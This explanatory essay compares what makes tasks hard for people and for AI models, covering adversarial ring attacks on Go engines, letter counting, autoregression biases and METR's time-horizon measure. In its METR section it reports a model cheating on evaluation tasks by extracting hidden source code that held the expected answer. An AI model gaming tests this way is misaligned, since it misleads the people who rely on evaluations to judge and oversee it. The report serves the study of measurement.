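6. An opponent who deliberately aims for these positions can make them common.

As for the fifth step, if one ordinary game in 10,000 led to a ring and the engine lost every such game, its overall win rate would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points. That is too small a difference to show up in any realistic number of test games.

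The second and third premises explain KataGo's original failure better than its later ones. Wu described ring positions as normally very rare, which fits the third premise. But KataGo has since trained on rings and still loses to new kinds of ring, so a shortage of examples isn't the whole explanation. How the network learns from them must also matter. This doesn't weaken the conclusion, because the fifth step requires only that such positions exist, whatever the cause.

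### Machine-made traps and human blind spots

One might object that these positions show little about how engines normally play, because a machine found them through an enormous search. The adversary used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in public play since KataGo's release in 2019. By contrast, people need no such search to find easy prompts that language models get wrong.

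This objection is right that searching for losses, like keeping only benchmark questions that models fail, can't show how often an engine fails in everyday use. But how someone found a position doesn't affect how hard it is. Once Pelrine had learned the attack, he could use it without a computer, and a player far weaker than KataGo could easily defend against it. Anyone relying on an engine against an opponent who wants it to fail should expect that opponent to search for losses too.

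The other objection is that people also have blind spots. Strong players have bad habits that a well-prepared opponent can exploit, and nobody has trained an adversary for a million games against a frozen copy of a professional. If someone could, the adversary might well find positions that the professional always gets wrong and a beginner gets right. The evidence from Go therefore doesn't show that people are more reliable overall than engines.

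The attack does show that people and engines fail on different positions, so an engine's average strength doesn't tell us which positions it will find hard. Someone who lost a ring of stones to a trick like this would probably look out for it next time, while an engine with a fixed network would keep losing to it. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting engines update themselves as attackers probe them, which would make the comparison with people fairer.

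## What makes a task hard for a person and for a model

Go engines lose to ring attacks partly because such positions rarely came up in their training. People and language models fail for other reasons, which depend on how they work and what they learned from. Someone who knows these reasons can often guess whether a person or a model will fail on a new task, and whether more time, a tool or a larger model would help.

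### Memory, speed and attention in people

The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that a person can keep only about four unrelated things in mind at once. Multiplying two four-digit numbers without paper requires remembering far more. Just before the last row, the person has to remember the eight digits of the question and a running total of up to seven digits. The work is also slow, because people do the steps one at a time and need roughly a second for each.

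In 1985 Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Herbert Simon gave people several versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs. The versions had the same legal moves but described them differently (in some, monsters passed globes to one another), and some took people 16 times as long as others. The researchers traced much of the difference to rules that were harder to remember and apply, which left people less capacity for planning. All the versions would be equally easy for a program that searches through the legal moves.

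People's attention also fades during a long task. In 1948 Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour.

Because of these limits, people find it hard to do long arithmetic, solve problems with many simultaneous conditions, or check thousands of similar records, all of which ordinary software does easily. Paper removes most of the memory limit and a calculator removes most of the rest, so how hard people find these tasks depends heavily on which aids the examiner allows.

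### Subjects that few people have studied

Some questions are hard for most people only because they never learned the subject. Suppose 4% of adults have studied a topic and 90% of them can answer a question on it, while everyone else guesses among five options. The solve rate is 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.2, or about 23%. A long calculation could have the same solve rate even though everyone has learned the arithmetic. A model trained on the textbooks should be able to answer the question about the topic easily, but that would be little evidence that it can do the calculation. We can't distinguish the two kinds of question by the general public's failure rates, but we can by testing people who have taken the course.

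Expertise depends on practice as well as facts. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to players for five seconds. A master could put about 16 pieces back in place and a beginner about four, but when the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Years of practice had taught the master to remember familiar groups of pieces as single units. A person can look up a missing fact in a minute, but a reference book can't replace that practice.

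### Why counting letters was difficult for models

"How many r's are in 'strawberry'?" is probably the best-known question that people find trivial and chatbots got wrong. The difficulty starts with how the text reaches the model. A program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, usually by a method called byte-pair encoding. To build its list of tokens, the method starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large collection of text, joins the pair into a new unit, and repeats until the list is full. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives the typical split of "strawberry" as "st", "raw" and "berry". From there, the model has to do the following:

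1. It receives three numbers, one for each piece. The number for "berry" contains no information about its letters.
2. It has to have learned the spelling of each piece from its training text. *CUTE* (2024), a test of such knowledge, stresses that models can only infer which characters make up a token.
3. It has to work out that the pieces contain 0, 1 and 2 r's, and add these up.
4. If it answers at once, it has to do all this while producing a single token, with nowhere to write down the partial counts.

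Spelling the word out first helps because the letters then appear separately in the model's own text. But it isn't always enough. One model in the *SST* study wrote out all ten letters correctly and still counted two r's.

*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested how much the splitting of words into tokens matters, using strings of 4 to 10 characters and seven models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time but gave the position of its last occurrence correctly only 32% of the time. Counting accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the word (−0.05), and a clearer negative correlation with the word's length (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31). When finding a letter's first position, models tended to make more errors if the letter was in a longer token (−0.23). Tokenization could still contribute to counting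 errors, because every model tested used byte-pair encoding. The weak correlation for counting shows only that the exact place where a word is split matters little.

Models do seem to hold some of the information they need to count letters. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tested 16 models and, after controlling for shortcuts such as the tendency of longer words to contain a letter more often, still found information about the count in 14 of them. The amount of information did not grow significantly with model size. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small open models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and traced this to later layers that suppress a count held in earlier ones.

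Larger models from 2026 mostly count letters in short words correctly if they write out the letters. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, asked six models five letter-counting questions, three of them about invented words, 100 times each with reasoning off and 100 times with it on.

| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on | Replies that broke the word into letters, reasoning off |
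|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 100% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6% | 96.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 100% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Claude models gained nothing from reasoning because they already spelled out the word in their replies. GPT-5.4 usually answered in one short sentence. When asked how many w's are in "waspbewwy", it was wrong all 100 times with reasoning off and right all 100 times with it on. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini got it right 9 times with reasoning off, so being larger didn't help GPT-5.4 on this question.

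A test of five short words is small, and developers may have trained models on the famous example. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports signs that they did, and shows that leading models in November 2025 answered the original question correctly but failed slight variants. Still, longer reasoning has nearly removed the effect for short words, and a one-line program removes it completely.

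In Tuck and Verma's Spelling Bee puzzles, where the task is to find words made from a given set of letters, no model's final list included a word with a forbidden letter, but the models missed many permitted words. Reasoning helped mostly by reducing wrong answers. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it raised the share of proposed words that were correct by 41 percentage points and the share of all solutions found by 21.

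### Long rows of identical items

Every model tested so far fails to count long rows of identical symbols, even with reasoning. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models increasingly long rows, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas between. Nearly all counted exactly up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317.

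Dai and Fan attribute this to a lack of landmarks. A model can write "I have counted 40 so far", but nothing in the row marks which item was the fortieth, so it can't find its place. They tested 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in the limit was zero, although the typical model wrote 224 times as much text with reasoning on. Across the release years they covered, the median limit rose only 1.6-fold, while the amount of text that models accept grew about 80-fold.

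Dai and Fan assume that a person with a pencil can count any number of items by crossing off each one. A model can't mark its input, but it could pass the row to a program that counts. To do that, it would have to copy the row exactly, and both models they tested on copying made errors beyond a few hundred items. A tool therefore solves the problem only if it can read the original row.

Longer reasoning also does little when the hard part is reading a picture. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 visual items. GPT-5.5 got two right (2.4%) with no reasoning and nine right (10.6%) at its highest reasoning setting, which cost nearly a hundred times as much per item. The three people tested scored far higher.

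### Likely and unlikely answers

A model that learns by predicting the next token becomes good at producing likely text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reasoned that this would interfere even with tasks that have one correct answer, however odd that answer is. (Autoregression is the technical name for predicting each piece of a sequence from the pieces before it.)

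One example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says, yet GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages that were likely sequences of words and only 13% of unlikely ones. It also did better with a shift of 13 places than with a shift of 12, and the 13-place version is over 100 times as common on the internet. When given a 12-place message whose correct decoding began "Well, it was not exactly planned", GPT-4 produced a fluent sentence about not being prepared for the apocalypse.

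Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of how this can happen:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(answer) × P(input | answer)

Suppose the model's work on the letters favours the correct message over a wrong one by 0.9 to 0.1, but the wrong message is 100 times as likely as a piece of text. The correct message then gets a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 100), or about 8%, compared with 90% if both messages were equally likely as text. More careful work on the letters reduces the effect of how likely each text is. If that work favours the correct message by 0.9999 to 0.0001, the correct message gets 99%, even though it is still the less likely text.

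Language models are trained to predict likely text, so they should do worse than people at applying simple rules when the result is strange. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it wasn't. Asked to count 29 letters, it answered 30, a number that people write much more often. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected models to fail, so these figures show the direction of the effect but not how often it matters in ordinary use. People probably make similar mistakes, since proofreaders overlook misprints in familiar phrases.

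OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that it did much better than earlier models, but that its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It handled rare versions of tasks about as well as common ones until the tests became harder. For example, when every word in a list began with the letter i, it sorted the list more reliably in alphabetical order than in reverse. Even where accuracy was nearly equal, it sometimes needed far more reasoning for the rare version. It scored 100% on acronyms made from each word's first letter and 99.9% on those made from the second, but used many more tokens on the second kind.

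It is an open question whether the cipher gap survives in the strongest models of 2026. Dai and Fan's results suggest that models still somewhat favour familiar answers. When the models miscounted, many of their answers were the same few round numbers, whatever the true total.

### Facts that few people wrote down

How hard a question is for a model also depends on how often its training text mentions the fact. In the Japanese quiz study by Sugiura and colleagues, questions whose answers had no Wikipedia entry were harder for GPT-4o but hardly any harder for people. The effect was different in the two weaker models.

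| Model | Failures, answer has an article | Failures, answer has no entry | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow 70B | 8.3% | 29.3% | 3.5 |
| Sarashina2 70B | 6.2% | 18.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 12.7% | 3.7 |

Better models failed less on both kinds of question, but the ratio stayed between three and four. The stronger model's ordering of the two kinds was therefore no more human-like. The missing Wikipedia entry may not itself be the cause, because answers with an entry also tend to be more common words, as Sugiura and colleagues point out.

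Because models learn facts largely from text, obscure but well-documented facts are easy for them and hard for people. Facts that everyone in one office or family knows but nobody has written down, such as which drawer holds the spare key, are easy for those people and hard for models. A search engine fills gaps in a model's memory when somebody has published the fact, but someone has to tell the model where the spare key is.

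### Answers that a program can check

After learning to predict text, recent models go through reinforcement learning, in which they try to solve problems and training strengthens what worked. Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* contrasts this with imitating human text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the version in which a program marks each attempt right or wrong, which suits mathematics and code.

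In one widely used training method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. If all eight pass or all eight fail, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Progress therefore comes from problems that the model sometimes solves and that a program can mark millions of times.

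Andrej Karpathy, in a post that Willison (2025) quotes, says the most predictive feature of whether neural networks will learn a task is whether the results can be checked. He adds that the model must be able to start again and make many attempts. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, goes further, claiming that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Nobody has measured this relationship, and it can't be literally proportional without a unit for verifiability.

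If it is roughly right that models do best at tasks a program can check, they should find olympiad mathematics and programming puzzles easy, though people find them hard. They should be worse at writing a tactful letter, because no program can mark it reliably. But checkability can't be the full explanation. Dubach reports in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that Karpathy uses it to explain why models fail the car wash question, yet the answer to that question is easy to check. Models may have lacked a large set of similar practice questions, which someone would have to write.

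The size of the gains from reinforcement learning is also in dispute. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) repeated several published comparisons, giving the trained and untrained models the same number of attempts and excluding test questions that had leaked into training data. Several of the reported improvements shrank a lot or disappeared. Training still depends on checking answers however much computing is used, but people can extend what a program can check, for example by writing test cases for a coding problem in advance.

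### Cognitive dark matter

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, proposed in March 2026 that models learn poorly those brain functions that shape behaviour but leave little trace in recorded text and images. A published proof, for example, shows none of the author's abandoned attempts or the moment of noticing a mistake. Mineault and colleagues name six such areas:

- judging one's own abilities and progress (metacognition)
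- changing strategy when the situation changes
- learning throughout life
- finding new explanations
- social and common-sense reasoning
- emotional intelligence

As a demonstration, researchers asked three leading models, ten times each, for a web page for practising three chess positions with checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code but often included impossible positions. The researchers argue that a novice programmer might struggle with the code but would check that the positions worked. When they repeatedly told Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code about the fault, it never switched to checking positions with the chess software it had already loaded.

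Mineault and colleagues sorted 37 benchmarks that companies had reported when launching three models, and found that very few tested the areas where they consider AI weak. Large collections of brain recordings mostly cover vision and language, at which AI does well. This is weak evidence that AI does poorly in other areas because data is missing, since developers didn't build today's models from brain recordings. Vision and language may be easier both to record and to learn. Mineault and colleagues also adopt a ranking that counts visual perception among the abilities AI has mastered, which is hard to reconcile with models misreading clocks.

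Their example of weak flexibility is the ARC-AGI series of puzzles. Scores on its newest version have since risen steeply, apparently without training on human brain data. This progress shows that a gap of this kind can shrink by ordinary means, but not that models are flexible in general.

As a remedy, they propose training on data about the process behind an answer, which could come from eye movements, people thinking aloud, brain recordings, or psychological models fitted to behaviour. They suggest about 500 hours of recordings as a first milestone. A fair test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with these data and the other with the same number of finished answers, and compare them on new tasks. If the hypothesis is right, the copy trained on process data will gain more than the other in the six areas, but no more on a control such as arithmetic.

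A failed test at 500 hours would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows how much data is needed. People might also attribute any surprising failure to dark matter after the fact. To avoid this, independent raters could score tasks on how much of the process ordinary text records, before any model attempts them. If the hypothesis is right, then among tasks people find equally easy, models should fail most on those with the lowest scores.

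### Long chains of dependent steps

Some features make a task harder for both people and models. The clearest is a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before, because every step adds another chance of error. The philosopher Toby Ord noticed in 2025 that AI agents' results on programming tasks fit this pattern, as if the agents were equally likely to fail in each stretch of work of the same length.

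If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the task length at which success falls to 80% should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or about 0.32, of the length at which it falls to 50%. Mineault and colleagues calculated this ratio from published results and found that it was about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, about 0.2 for leading models from GPT-4 onwards, and 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means that success falls off more slowly on long tasks. If three solvers with these ratios each have an even chance on a 90-minute task, their success curves imply the following chances on a 16-hour one.

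| Ratio | Chance of finishing the 16-hour task |
|---|---|
| 0.32 (constant risk) | 0.06% |
| 0.19 (recent models) | 3% |
| 0.04 (people) | 20% |

People's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, which Mineault and colleagues attribute to people's ability to notice and repair their own mistakes. Another explanation is that the human figures combine people of different skill. If some can do nearly any of the tasks and others only the short ones, the overall success rate will fall slowly even if nobody repairs anything. Telling the explanations apart would take many attempts by the same people at tasks of different lengths.

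Writing things down helps both people and models. Three models that Dai and Fan tested could follow chains of instructions several times longer than the longest row they could count, because they could note the current value after each step. Tools also help both, by turning many steps into one. Among problems of the same kind, one with a longer chain of steps should therefore be harder for both, unless one of them has a tool that does the whole chain at once.

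## Human working time as a measure of difficulty

If long chains of steps are harder for people and machines alike, the time a person needs for a job might measure its difficulty for both. METR, a non-profit research organisation, built a widely cited measure of AI progress on this idea. The measure, called the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model with a two-hour time horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes several times faster than the person.

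### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. The calculation has five steps:

1. They collected 170 tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script and takes a person three seconds. One of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.
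2. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes of one hour and four hours count as two hours.
3. Each model attempted each task about eight times.
4. For each model, the researchers fitted an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. The time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

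The curve has the formula

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(log h − log t)))

where t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon and s is a slope that sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

This is the Rasch model with log h as the solver's ability, log t as the item's difficulty, and a slope for each model. METR sets difficulty in advance from people's working time instead of estimating it from solvers' failures, so the result is in hours and one model's result doesn't depend on how other models did. But the formula then assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for every model, and that tasks of equal length are equally hard. How well human time approximates difficulty for models has to be tested against data.

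The calculation largely leaves out people's failures. Only 286 of about 460 human attempts at the longer tasks counted as successes, and on the longest tasks the success rate was often below 50%. Kwa and colleagues excluded the failures because many contractors gave up for reasons that don't apply to models, such as a payment scheme that rewarded them for moving on. When the researchers calculated a 50% horizon for the contractors as they would for a model, it was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low.

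### How slowly success falls with length

On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula that connects them:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/s)

The ratio 27/289 is about 0.093, so s = ln(1/4)/ln(0.093), or about 0.58. On a task twice as long as the 50% horizon, the odds of success are (1/2)^0.58, or 0.67 to 1, a 40% chance. Under a constant risk of failure, the chance would be 25%.

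| Human time | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

So a task's length only weakly predicts whether this model will complete it. The shallow slope also makes the horizon very sensitive to small gains. If Opus 4.5's success on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes rose from 50% to 60%, and the slope stayed the same, its horizon would double.

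METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for this horizon. In a METR post on common misreadings of the measure (2026), Thomas Kwa says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He adds that the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, because the curve has only two parameters. Better results on very long tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon.

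### How well human time predicts success

In the original paper, the logarithm of human time explained 83% of the variance in success rates averaged over all the models, a correlation of about −0.91. But the tasks ranged from about a second to 30 hours, which raises the correlation because success rates differed so much between the shortest and longest tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, solved all of the tasks that take people under a minute, 58% of a varied set of tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours, and 4% of a set of eight-hour research tasks.

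Tasks that take people the same amount of time can vary a lot in how hard they are for a model. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at a given length is therefore mostly an average over tasks the model can do and tasks it can't.

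Models also tend to succeed on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.7 between two models' success rates across tasks. After they removed the part of the success rates that human time predicts, a correlation of 0.38 remained, so something other than human time makes some tasks harder for models in general.

In one experiment, a change that made a task harder for people made it easier for a model. The task was to find a fact in a folder of reports. When the researchers gave the files meaningless names and stopped naming the report in the question, the time people took rose from 24 to 53 minutes, while the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original question called the report the "AR report", but its name was "ARA report". o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely.

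Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumed link between time and difficulty on METR's newer set of 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models, much as a Rasch analysis does, and let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time. Human time was a good predictor overall, but difficulty for models barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the same relationship to hold for longer tasks, which have yet to be built.

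Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because its formula ignores differences between tasks of equal length. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model allows for such differences. For the strongest AI models, it produces nearly the same curves as a version of METR's formula that gives every AI model the same slope, which is evidence against an error as large as tenfold for those models.

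### The latest horizons

The values below come from two sets of tasks, so small differences between models mean little. GPT-5's estimated horizon, for example, rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes when METR moved to the newer set in January 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Task set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | original |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 4 minutes | newer |
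| o1 | 2024 | 39 minutes | original |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes | original |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | original |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | newer |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 2026 | at least 16 hours | newer |

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every 207 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

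Few of the long tasks have measured human times. In the newer set, 29% of all tasks rely on an expert's estimate because METR had too few usable timings, and Kwa says that most of the longer tasks do. If the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, the horizons of the strongest models are wrong in the same direction. *BRIDGE* (2026) predicts human completion time from models' results, which could save the cost of timing people. But times produced this way can't test whether people and models find the same tasks hard, because the method already assumes that the two are related.

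Cheating also makes the horizon uncertain. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. As an invented example, suppose a model solves 35% of 16-hour tasks without cheating, passes another 25% by cheating and fails the rest. Its success rate is 35% if cheating counts as failure, 47% if the tester discards those runs, and 60% if cheating counts as success. With the slope worked out above, the horizons would be about 6, 13 and 32 hours respectively. METR does not consider its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

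METR has since relied on other evidence as well. In September 2026, METR (2026) used five tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

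### Tedium, familiarity and software

A task can take people a long time because it is tedious rather than difficult. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, notes that AI quickly does some jobs that would take people an extremely long time, so human time can't explain every gain in ability. METR replies that a thousand one-hour maths problems are one-hour tasks done a thousand times, because they could be divided among many people. Its long tasks are single pieces of work, such as debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

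This reply covers repetition but not slow stretches inside a task. Kwa and colleagues reviewed recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A model does these things almost instantly, which may partly explain why difficulty for models hardly rises across tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes.

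People also differ in how well they know the work. On a few real problems in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and models failed at it in all of about 30 attempts. Models' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. METR therefore advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. This makes the scale clearer, but a two-hour task could then take an experienced employee only a few minutes.

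Most of the tasks involve software, and METR agrees that horizons in other fields differ enormously. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. He estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

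In some fields, human time may not predict models' success at all, and then a time horizon has no clear meaning. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the two had a low correlation on questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of paid work. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer test uses freelance programming jobs, whose prices should roughly follow the hours they take. Those prices did not correlate with models' success, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

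Even within software, the choice of tasks may favour models. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, points out that only 14 tasks lay in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, and that most were of kinds that AI companies deliberately train on. Kwa concedes that companies can train on anything a program can score, which makes it hard to build such tests without overestimating real performance.

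Few comparisons use real tasks, but OpenAI has figures for its own research work. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The success rate fell by 11 percentage points when task length doubled, close to the 10 points calculated above for Claude Opus 4.5.

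The kind of task made a much larger difference than its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models. If success kept falling at the rate seen between the two length bands, a task would have to be about 40 times as long to produce that gap. Some kinds of task may be longer than others, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave agents as the models improved.

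Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that extrapolations of METR's horizons greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's two success rates would put the 50% horizon at a little over two hours, far below the 12 hours METR gave Claude Opus 4.6. Part of this gap could come from a difference in whose working time is measured. If OpenAI's figures refer to staff who know the code, a task that takes them two hours might take a contractor ten or more. But that wouldn't explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicted.

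### Reasoning length and response time

Other researchers compare how long people take over short puzzles with how much text models write while reasoning about them. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), de Varda and colleagues report that the two rise together. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports a similar pattern for dilemmas about which online posts to allow.

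Question length alone could produce such a correlation, because longer questions take longer to read and may prompt longer answers. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) examines how people and models choose the best explanation for something. In that study, question length alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in the time people took. After the researchers removed its effect, a clear correlation remained for at least one model, GPT-OSS-120B, which is some evidence that the same questions are demanding for people and models.

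The correlation between how long models reason and how long people take doesn't show that they get the same questions wrong. The main analysis pooled right and wrong answers, and using only the right ones did not change the correlations significantly. A model could reason longest over the questions that slow people down and still answer them all correctly. Longer reasoning doesn't ensure success either, as Dai and Fan's rows of identical symbols showed. De Varda and colleagues have replied to critics that the length of reasoning is linked to accuracy, but a link between a model's effort and its own mistakes wouldn't show that people make mistakes on the same questions.

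Working time may also be a poor measure of difficulty when people give up. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) argues that people disengage where reasoning models carry on. If people quickly abandon the hardest questions, those questions will have short response times and look easy. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of a model's effort, as *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) acknowledges, because a model may do more computation on some tokens than on others.

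Human and machine effort may also agree only among similar questions, since the relationship between them turned negative when different families of puzzles were pooled in the study by Wang, Insulla and Montanari.

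## Grade level, mental age and PhD level as scales for machines

METR's time horizon measures a machine's ability in hours of human work. Human-referenced scales, which are more familiar, describe a machine's ability by the kind of person who scores the same. For example, people say that a chatbot does maths at fifth-grade level, understands other minds like a nine-year-old, or knows as much as someone with a PhD.

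Someone who hears that a pupil works at fifth-grade level will expect her to manage nearly everything from the first four grades too, including things nobody tested. Drawing the same conclusion about a machine takes three premises:

1. For people, the items form one order, so that anyone who solves the harder ones nearly always solves the easier ones.
2. The machine finds the items hard in the same order.
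3. The test samples each level fairly, so that success on its items is good evidence of success on the rest of what people at that level can do.

The first premise is roughly true of many school subjects, because teachers build each year's work on the year before. It is much less true of adults. A lawyer and an electrician can each do things the other can't, and neither is a level below the other.

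### Two solvers with the same score

Suppose a test has 20 items, four from each of grades 1 to 5. A child and a model both solve 12, and the tester reports that both work at a third-grade level.

| Grade of the items | Child solves | Model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Total | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

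The child fails only items from the top two grades, while the model's failures are spread over all five. The best guess is therefore that the model solves about 60% of items from any grade, which changes nearly every prediction one would make from the grade-level label.

| New items | Child | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 items from grades 1 to 3 | solves about 12 | solves about 7 |
| 8 items from grades 4 and 5 | solves about 0 | solves about 5 |
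| 20 items with the original mix | solves about 12 | solves about 12 |

Only the last prediction holds for both the child and the model. A teacher could also use the label to decide that the child is ready for fourth-grade work, but the model has no next grade to move up to.

The Rasch model would give both solvers the same ability, since its estimate depends only on the total score, but under it the child's pattern of answers is much more likely than the machine's. Suppose item difficulty rises by one unit per grade, from −2 to 2. For a fixed total, the chance of any pattern of answers is proportional to e raised to minus the sum of the solved items' difficulties. That sum is −12 for the child and −1 for the machine, so the child's pattern is e¹¹, or about 60,000, times as likely. A tester who checked the pattern would see at once that the label doesn't fit the machine.

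Four items per grade is very few, because a solver who gets all four right could still have a true solve rate as low as 40%. We trust the prediction about the child mainly because schools have watched millions of children learn arithmetic in this order, and nobody has comparable experience with models.

### Grade equivalents

Testing specialists already distrust these scales when they are used on people. A common one is the grade-equivalent score, which gives a school year and month, so 6.3 means the third month of sixth grade.

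A score of 6.3 doesn't show that a fourth grader is ready for sixth grade, though parents often conclude that it does. Central Rivers AEA (2017), a regional education agency in Iowa, warns against this conclusion because the fourth-grade test contains no sixth-grade content and the child has never studied any. The score shows only that she did much better than the average fourth grader on the day. The third premise above fails because the test doesn't sample sixth-grade work.

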